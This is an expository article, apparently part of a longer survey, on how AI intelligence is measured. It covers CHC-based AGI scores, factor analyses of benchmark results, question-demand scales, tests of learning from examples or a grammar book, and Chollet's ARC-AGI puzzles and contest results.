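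These totals are also old. In August 2026 the project's web page, by Hendrycks and colleagues, listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the 2025 figures. Newer models would probably do better on at least some of the ten abilities. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least 80% of the abstract matrices in *VRIQ*.

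### Other weights and other lists

The total depends heavily on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system loses only 10 points out of 100 if it can't retain anything between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also questions the plain average. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which penalises uneven profiles. This would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because one of its scores is zero. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same CHC model but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a chatbot with perfect scores on everything else would get 50%.

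Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside it.

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparable scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They also list ten abilities, but theirs include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They would give the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people each system outperforms on each ability, without an overall total.

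The human sample would fix a weakness in the earlier scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, from calculus to rhythm. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, so it is hard to say how far GPT-5's 57% is from a typical person's score.

The DeepMind scheme is still only a plan. It includes profiles of three imaginary systems but no real ones, because several of the abilities don't have good tests yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to create these tests.

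The two schemes also differ on speed, which earns up to 10 points in one and is not among the ten abilities in the other. A person's speed on simple tasks reflects something about the person, but a chatbot's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection, so a company could raise its model's score by installing faster chips. The DeepMind researchers would still measure speed, but separately. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a chatbot's notes would count towards its memory. They acknowledge that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

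### How factor analysis works

Whether the human list fits models is partly a statistical question. If fluid reasoning is a distinct ability in models, then models that do well on one reasoning test should do especially well on other reasoning tests. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among scores on many tests.

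Suppose a large number of models take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.7. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. Then add up each model's three scores. The variance of the sum is the three variances plus twice each of the three correlations:

3 + 2 × (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 7.2

Adding three scores also inflates the scale, so we divide by 3, which leaves 2.4. The sum therefore accounts for 2.4/3 = 80% of the total variance. No other weighting of the three tests accounts for more, so statisticians call the sum the first principal component.

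The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because three uncorrelated tests would still give 33%. A stricter version of the method counts only the variation the tests share and excludes what is specific to each test, including random error. In this example it gives 70%, and each test correlates with the shared factor at √0.7, or about 0.84. Published studies use both versions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

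### Factors in models' scores

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), accounted for 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

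With only 29 models, the three-factor solution did not fit the data well. It scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual minimum. A second analysis with a method better suited to small samples produced similar groups.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and kept 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four of the CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

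However, the four human abilities did not appear as separate factors. When Ilić and Gignac fitted a model with all four, it produced impossible negative variances. A version that worked had the general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with specialised knowledge.

These labels can fit a test badly. In HellaSwag, for example, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with one of their reading tests and at only 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test they had also classed as fluid reasoning. In the 2023 study, Burnell and colleagues labelled HellaSwag as knowledge, but it ended up in the comprehension group.

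This is stronger evidence against the labels than against the CHC model itself. None of the 12 tests was a matrix test, and two of the three fluid reasoning tests were school mathematics. Ilić and Gignac describe these measures as acceptable at best. Tests that psychologists designed to separate the four abilities might have separated them in models too.

Newer analyses also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%, but also finds two further factors that were larger than chance would produce.

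*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined whether the factor has changed over time. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised but acknowledges that the samples are too small to establish this. A simpler explanation may be that the best models were close to full marks on some of these tests by late 2024. When nearly every model gets the same high score on a test, its correlations with other tests are mostly noise.

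### From a common factor to general intelligence

Many psychologists take the general factor in people as evidence of a general ability. But Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor they found in models reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired from training data.

A strong factor shows that models that were better at one thing were usually better at others. This can be true of a group of weak models, so the factor doesn't measure how able the models are. The average model in their sample got only 18% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right.

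One possible cause is model size. If size correlates with scores on each test at 0.84, and the tests have nothing else in common, any two tests will correlate at 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7, as in the three-test example. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed are correlated among children aged four to twelve because all three increase with age, not because a single ability causes them.

Parameter count explains only part of the correlation between tests in Ilić and Gignac's data. It correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and the average test correlated with the factor at 0.81, so parameter count should correlate with a typical test at about 0.81 × 0.54 = 0.44. If nothing else linked the tests, two of them would correlate at about 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19, far below the observed 0.73. But this calculation understates the role of scale, because the benefit of extra parameters levels off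 and because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to separate the size of language models from their ability. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences a few underlying capabilities, which in turn influence test scores, and the scores also contain measurement error. On public leaderboard results, this model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis once its simplicity was taken into account, and the dominant factor, apparently a stand-in for size, disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than an existing method.

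This makes size a strong candidate to explain much of the general factor, but it doesn't rule out general ability. A larger network might score higher on every test because it has a better general method of reasoning, or because it has room for more separate skills. Comparing models of the same size and training budget, as psychologists compare children of the same age, would remove size as an explanation but would not show which of these two possibilities is right.

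Models are also not independent of one another. Many are modified versions of the same few originals, and competing developers train similar networks on overlapping web text. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, which catches obvious copies but misses versions of one model with very different names. Two closely related models add less information than two unrelated ones, so the effective sample may be much smaller than 591. Krakauer adds that developers work to improve scores on well-known tests. A company that trains on practice material for all the popular tests will raise its models' scores on all of them, which by itself makes the tests correlate.

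Psychologists disagree about what causes the general factor, even in people. Some think there is a single underlying capacity, such as the efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without one. If each test draws equally on ten small, unrelated skills, and any two tests share seven of them, the tests will correlate at 0.7 even though there is no general ability. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop, as when reading improves vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

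All these explanations predict positive correlations, so finding such correlations in models can't show which explanation applies. The correlations could also have different causes in people and in models. Showing that a model has a general ability has to rely on other evidence, such as success on kinds of problems it wasn't prepared for.

### Rating the questions instead of ranking the models

The results of factor analysis can also change whenever someone adds new models or tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating what each question demands on 18 scales they wrote, which run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how long a question takes and how unusual it is. A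 puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

They left out human abilities such as working memory and processing speed because they thought measuring these would reveal little about AI systems. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on.

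A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, provided the question demands no more than that on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If the researchers had included many more copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike an IQ, this number doesn't depend on who else took the test.

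Researchers can also use the ratings to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models. Each program estimated the chance of a right answer, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

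To measure accuracy, they took pairs of questions, one that the model had got right and one that it had got wrong, and checked how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would achieve 50%. The averages, which give more weight to the stronger models, were:

- 84% for new questions from familiar tasks
- 81% for tasks that the program had not trained on
- 75% for whole benchmarks that it had not trained on

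The estimated chances of success were also close to the actual success rates, differing by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but worse on new tasks (79%) and much worse on new benchmarks.

This is better evidence for the third condition than a correlation between two total scores, because it concerns particular questions from tests that weren't used to train the program. But all the benchmarks consist of written questions, so the results don't show that the scales would predict how well a model does a job. They also don't show that a model solves a question with the ability that the scale describes. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* gives the example of a question about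 the distance between two villages, which seems to require geometry, but a model could answer it if it had memorised the distance.

The scale for unusual questions is an attempt to deal with contamination. It rates how uncommon a task is and how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or online, so it covers both exact copies and questions of the same kind. Including it lets the prediction program account for the chance that a model succeeds on a demanding question because the question is familiar. But GPT-4o assigns the rating from the question alone, without searching any model's training data, so it may rate a question as unusual even when a private training set contains thousands of similar ones.

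*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* extends the comparison to 21 models and adds a human reference point, using 183 questions from an international school test. On every group of scales where a comparison was possible, the best models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 between mid-2023 and mid-2024. At least one model has since passed level 5 in every group of scales, but no question is rated above 5. The highest scores therefore reflect how reliably a model answers questions below its limit, and finding that limit would require harder questions.

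## Learning a new written character from one example

Most of the tests so far measure what a model can do with knowledge and skills it already has, so the results depend heavily on its training data. A test of learning gives the test taker a little teaching material about something it doesn't know, such as a strange letter or an obscure language. Better learners need less material. Contamination should matter less in these tests, because no training data can contain the answer to a question about a newly invented letter.

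### Omniglot

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, built a test of one-example learning from Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The test taker sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Forty people chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing, and might have done better if they had answered more slowly or been rewarded for accuracy.

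The computer programs first trained on background alphabets that did not appear in the test.

| Errors in % | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' program | 3.3 | 4.0 to 4.3 |
| Siamese network, designed for this task | 8.0 | – |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5 | 22.3 to 24.0 |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8 | – |

The researchers' program treats a character as a set of instructions for moving a pen. It makes up a new one in three steps:

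1. It picks a number of strokes, and a number of small movements within each stroke, as often as those numbers occur in the background alphabets.
2. It fills each stroke with movements from a library it learned from those alphabets. Each movement depends on the one before.
3. It places each stroke on its own, or attaches it to the start, end or middle of an earlier one.

To draw the character, the program varies the strokes slightly, as a hand would, and adds ink. The probability of the whole process is a product:

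P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing)

To recognise a character, the program searches for the pen movements most likely to have produced the image, keeps the five best sets, and calculates how probable each of the 20 options is given those sets. In one example, the correct option had a log-probability of −646, and two wrong ones had −1,276 and −1,794.

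The program can also use the same instructions to draw new examples of a character. Judges saw nine examples drawn by people beside nine drawn by the program and had to say which set was the program's. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When the researchers removed what the program had learned about how drawings of the same character vary, judges were right 80% of the time.

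### More alphabets, fewer errors

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed what other researchers had done with the set. Several neural networks had error rates below 5%, but usually on a changed test. Their developers had trained them on 40 alphabets, turned every character into four by rotating it in steps of 90 degrees, and taken the answer options from different alphabets, which makes the characters easier to tell apart. The results for the prototypical network, one leading design, show how much these changes helped.

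| Training characters | Options come from | Errors in % |
|---|---|---|
| 146, from 5 alphabets | One alphabet | 30.1 |
| 964, from 30 alphabets | One alphabet | 13.7 |
| 3,856, including rotated copies | One alphabet | 6.0 |
| 4,800, including rotated copies, from 40 alphabets | Different alphabets | 4.0 |

In the first three rows, the network answers the same kind of question from one example, but its errors fall from 30% to 6% with more preparation. Another network, trained on characters that its developers had rotated and distorted, had an error rate of 1.5%, well below the human figure. Lake and colleagues accept random distortions as a stand-in for the human visual system but object to the extra characters, because most people can read only one or a few alphabets. On the original test, the best network still had an error rate of 7.3%. Two years later, *A Relational Model for One-Shot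 Classification* (2021) noted that most published work still used the easier version.

The researchers' own program needed only five alphabets, but they had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes and had trained it on recordings of people's pen movements as well as on images. A fair comparison of learners must therefore account for built-in knowledge and earlier practice as well as the examples in the test, as François Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency does.

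### Examples in a prompt

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed on a large scale that a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Its adjustable numbers stay the same, so whatever it learns disappears with the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains these lines:

- A joy from start to finish: positive
- Two hours I will never get back: negative
- The plot goes nowhere:

A model that continues with "negative" may have learned the rule from the two examples. But it has trained on many film reviews, so the examples may only have shown it which familiar task to do.

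In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues tested this by giving the examples random labels, so a glowing review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". Accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell only slightly, for GPT-3 and other models. The models evidently made little use of the pairing between reviews and labels, and the examples helped mainly by showing the type of text, the possible labels and the format.

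A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels consistently. A model that learns from the examples should now label the third review "positive", while one that only recognises the task should still label it "negative". Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning, but the largest tended to follow the reversed labels. Large models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

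These findings are compatible. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so it is sensible for a model to fall back on the labels' ordinary meaning, and doing so does not show that it would ignore a consistent rule. The results with reversed labels show that large models could learn such a rule. They had very little to learn, though, because they already knew what a favourable review looks like and only had to swap two words.

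### A language from one grammar book

Translating an unknown language requires much more new knowledge than learning a character. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues chose Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with almost no text online, for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar book, a Kalamang word list with English descriptions, and 375 sentences in both languages. The model is given all or part of this material in its prompt and translates 50 short sentences in each direction.

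The usual score, chrF, measures how much a translation overlaps with the correct answer in short sequences of letters, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results for translation into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues' best model scored 45.8, but it could take in only parts of the book at a time. A linguist who worked from the same materials scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its prompt, scored 59.1. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1, it scored 56.6 with the materials and 17.4 without them, so the materials accounted for most of its score.

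This is much better evidence of learning than reversed film reviews, but a lead of two points over one person on 50 easy sentences shows little about who learns better. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) add in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the linguist may have learned some Kalamang from the test sentences.

Aycock and colleagues also tested which part of the book helped the model. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, less than a fifth of the text, from its explanations of the grammar, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their scores use chrF++, which also takes word order into account, so they are not comparable with the figures above.

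| What the model received | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations were less useful than a plain word list. The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, but only 0.7 points higher when the researchers laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word translations. Across all prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly vocabulary and sentence patterns, with little sign that it applied the stated rules.

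*Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) objects that a grammar book without its examples may confuse a model. That could make the score for the explanations too low, but it does not affect the comparison between the examples and the whole book. Shaw and colleagues' trial found a similar result with GPT-4.1, which scored 56.7 with sentence pairs alone and 58.2 with the grammar added, a difference well within the margin of error.

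Grammar books may be partly at fault, because linguists write them to describe a language, not to teach it. Shaw and colleagues asked a linguist to translate 102 sentences using a grammar and a dictionary of Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa. The linguist had a chrF score of 19.3. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with a dictionary and example sentences, and 17.7 with a dictionary and the full grammar. All three scores are far below those for Kalamang, probably because the Kanuri sentences were longer and closer to everyday writing.

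### Invented laws and repeated games

The Kalamang grammar is free to download, so newer models may have trained on it. Test writers can avoid this by making up the material. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 documents written by experts, with 1,899 tasks about them. Some documents set out the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of a new programming language, some alter known facts, and some cover specialised or very recent material. A model without the documents solved less than 1% of the tasks, which is good evidence that it did not already know the answers.

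With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7%. It solved 18.1% of the tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulation, and about 24% of those in which the document stated the rules.

These figures look low partly because of the scoring. A task has about 17 criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only 0.92¹⁷ ≈ 24% of the tasks if the criteria were independent. In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery using a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro consulted the manual and correctly rejected the command, but it failed because its alternative plan left out the required airspace request. More than a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers also broke formatting instructions, which have little to do with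 learning.

These models date from 2025, and scores on such tests can change quickly. On *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test of unconventional scientific thinking, GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of the time, its successor GPT-5.5 21.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 26.4%. Extra help during the test can also raise scores. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 went from 21.1% to 25.8% on CL-bench when it received notes on the skills each document required.

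Another way to measure learning is to let a model repeat a task and see how much it improves. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. A model plays ten games and knows that only the last two count, so it can explore in the first eight. It can write notes, which are its only way to keep details after its earlier input is condensed. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and that they improve almost as much as people do. Improvement is more informative than the final score because a model that already knew the game well would start with a high score and have less room to improve.

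### Training on learning itself

Invented material can also leak. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a pilot study with made-up language rules, in which ChatGPT appeared to recall parts of at least one rule weeks later. It may have been trained on the rule, but ChatGPT can also keep notes between conversations. For the paper's main experiment, the researchers searched several public collections of training text for pieces of their rules.

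Such a search cannot detect practice at learning from this sort of material, which is a more general kind of preparation. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, deliberately gave two small models this practice. The models translated sentences from or into eleven languages and dialects, with dictionary entries, example sentences and often passages of grammar in the prompt, and earned higher rewards for translations closer to the correct one. The researchers then tested them on Kalamang and four other languages that were not in this training. One model's average chrF score across the five languages rose from 18 to 27, and its score for translation into Kalamang rose from 26 to 35.

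A second version of the model was trained on the same prompts, but by imitating the correct translations. It did better than the rewarded version on the languages it had practised, yet its average on the five new ones fell to 9, half its score before any practice. The model learned particular languages from imitation, but from rewards it seems to have learned how to use a dictionary and examples. That is a useful skill, and people also come to a new language with years of practice at learning. But the improvement came from same-kind overlap, because every practice prompt had the same layout as the test and only the language was new. Teaching the model something other than a language, such as the rules of an invented game, would show whether it had become a better learner in general.

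Training on one kind of material can sometimes help with a very different kind. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial sequences with a known structure, with no real text. It has to work out everything it knows about a natural language from the prompt. Its developers can list everything it was trained on. When a chatbot's training data is private, outsiders cannot tell how much of a high learning score comes from learning during the test and how much from earlier training.

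## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: inferring a rule from a few examples

Even a test of learning partly measures preparation if a model can practise learning from grammar books or game manuals. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that takes preparation into account and published a set of coloured-grid puzzles to go with it. These puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, are the best-known attempt at a reasoning test that nobody can prepare for.

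### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays it well must have learned it, and people who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore evidence of intelligence in a person.
2. A machine can have the same skill without being able to learn anything else. Programmers can write the method in by hand, or they can supply enough training data.
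3. If developers know a task in advance, they can buy as much skill at it as they like, so skill at that task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine.
4. A better measure is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, which Chollet calls skill-acquisition efficiency.

The part about training data is the least obvious, and Chollet supports it with an imaginary program. The program plays a video game by finding the screen most similar to the current one in a huge table and making the move listed there. With enough entries, it can play any game well. Adding more entries improves its play but doesn't help it cope with a different game. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way.

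The first three steps are a good argument against treating skill as proof of intelligence. The fourth proposes a definition of intelligence, which Chollet offers as one useful definition among several. One odd result is that a system that can already do a task gets almost no credit for doing it, although psychologists count acquired knowledge as part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it.

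### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's definition is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- Skill is how well the system does the task once it has finished learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system has to work out for itself. It excludes anything already contained in the system at the start or in the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
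- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning the task. For a chatbot, this includes whatever it picked up in training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale.

The full version also gives more weight to tasks that people value more, and averages over the different courses that learning might take.

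Suppose two programs both end up with a skill of 0.8 at the same task. The numbers below are invented.

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to this kind of task | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Trained on similar tasks | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the newcomer, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. For the trained program, it is 0.8 × 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.2. An ordinary test would give both the same score, but by Chollet's definition the newcomer is four times as intelligent on this task.

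Skill is the only one of the four terms that anyone can currently measure. Chollet defines the other three through Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly, and accepts that a full account of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. The puzzles are meant to avoid this problem by keeping the other terms roughly equal for everyone. Each puzzle requires only very basic knowledge, comes with a few examples, and has a new rule. A score still measures only skill, so if one system has practised much more than another, their scores don't show which is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

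Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a universal scale. Human intelligence is quite specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which helps with many sports but not with living on Venus. A measure therefore has to specify a range of tasks, and Chollet thinks the human range is the only sensible choice.

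Leike and Hutter's proof supports this view. If a universal score always depends on somebody's choice of programming language, it seems better to choose the tasks openly. But Chollet's formula has the same weakness, since it also depends on program lengths.

### Solving a task

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test taker then gets a new input and must construct its output. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if its size and every cell are right. Current contests allow two attempts, while Chollet originally allowed three. The tasks have no answer options, so a test taker can't find the answer by comparing them, as networks did with RAVEN.

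One easy task uses grids of three rows and three columns. Each row of the input has one grey cell, and each row of the output is a single colour. Two examples and a test built on its rule might look like this:

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, position of grey cell | right | middle | left |
| Example 1, colour of output row | green | yellow | red |
| Example 2, position of grey cell | left | middle | left |
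| Example 2, colour of output row | red | yellow | red |
| Test, position of grey cell | middle | right | left |
| Test, colour of output row | ? | ? | ? |

In both examples, the colour of each row matches the position of its grey cell: left gives red, middle gives yellow and right gives green. The colour doesn't depend on which row it is, because the top row is green in one example and red in the other, even though the middle row is yellow in both. The answer is a yellow row, a green row and a red row.

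Other tasks involve moving a shape until it touches another, continuing a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles, completing a symmetrical pattern, or picking the shape that occurs most often. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge the tasks require to what psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that children have very early. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled exactly what core knowledge includes.

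### Secret tasks and human testers

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs yearly contests on the puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe three main sets of ARC-AGI-2 tasks:

- The public training tasks show what the puzzles are like. Developers may use them as they wish.
- The 120 semi-private tasks are unpublished, but the Foundation uses them to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the companies' servers.
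- The 120 private tasks decide the contest. Entrants hand over their programs, which run without internet access, so neither the entrants nor an AI company sees these tasks.

Developers often report their own results on a public evaluation set. Scores on it are weaker evidence because the tasks and answers are online.

Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation gave each task to between 2 and 10 members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can do the tasks without training, but not that a typical person would score 100%, because a task that two people solved and eight failed would still qualify.

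### From 20% to 91%

Scores on both tests have risen greatly. The scores in the table are for private tasks, except o3's, which are for semi-private tasks.

| Date | Test | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | icecuber | about 20 |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects | 53.5 |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7 and 87.5 |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03 |
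| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | 91.25 |

The winning program of 2020, icecuber, tried combinations of simple, human-designed operations, such as mirroring a grid or cutting out a shape, until one combination turned every example input into its output. Longer rules are hard to find this way because the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two, a million of three and 100 million of four.

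This approach has improved slowly. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a newer search program that solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, or 27.5%, with up to 64 minutes for each. Some of the credit belongs to the people who chose the operations, as with the Perl program that took IQ tests.

The jump to 53.5% in 2024 came from test-time training. A developer first trains a neural network on many grid puzzles, then trains it a little more on the examples of each new task. A program can turn three examples into many training exercises. It can hide each example in turn and have the network predict it from the other two, which gives three exercises. Rotating and mirroring the grids produces eight versions of each, for a total of 24, and swapping colours produces many more.

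About a month later, OpenAI announced that o3, one of the first reasoning models, had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The model could propose a rule in its written reasoning, check it against the examples and try another. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that o3 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The benchmark's rules allow this, but it means neither model was new to the format.

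ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules more complex. NVARC won the 2025 contest with test-time training and large amounts of artificially generated practice material, at 20 cents per task. Commercial models could use far more computing power. According to Chollet and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 31% right at 81 cents per task. A company called Poetiq raised this to 54% with a harness, the software around a model that controls the model's input, memory and tools. The harness made the model check and revise its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost to $31 per task, about 38 times as much. Repeated revision works well here because the model can test each proposed rule against the examples and reject any rule that gets even one of them wrong.

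In December 2025, Poetiq used GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public evaluation set for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The article describes that score as well above human level.

The Foundation announced the 2026 contest results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private tasks and that three other teams also passed the contest's 85% target. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so they did not use the leading commercial models while solving the tasks.

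*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top-ranked system, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an open language model, compressed to fit on the contest's four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model worked separately on each task, writing programs that might capture the rule and testing them on the examples. Another step then inspected and revised their answers. Icecuber also searched for a program, but it tried combinations from a fixed list, while the language model could suggest likely programs. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices rather than a single decisive one.

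Older methods still help on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a search program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. This program and NVARC's system evidently solve partly different tasks, since together they scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either had scored alone. However, the scores may come from different sets of tasks.

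These percentages are a poor measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the systems, finds that some with similar accuracy differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand. Cost is itself only a stand-in for what Chollet's formula requires, because the price of running a model doesn't include what the model learned beforehand.

### Tiny networks trained on the puzzles

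A few researchers have gone to the opposite extreme, using very small networks that have never trained on ordinary text or pictures.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45 | 8 |
| Vakde's network | – | 44 | 7 |

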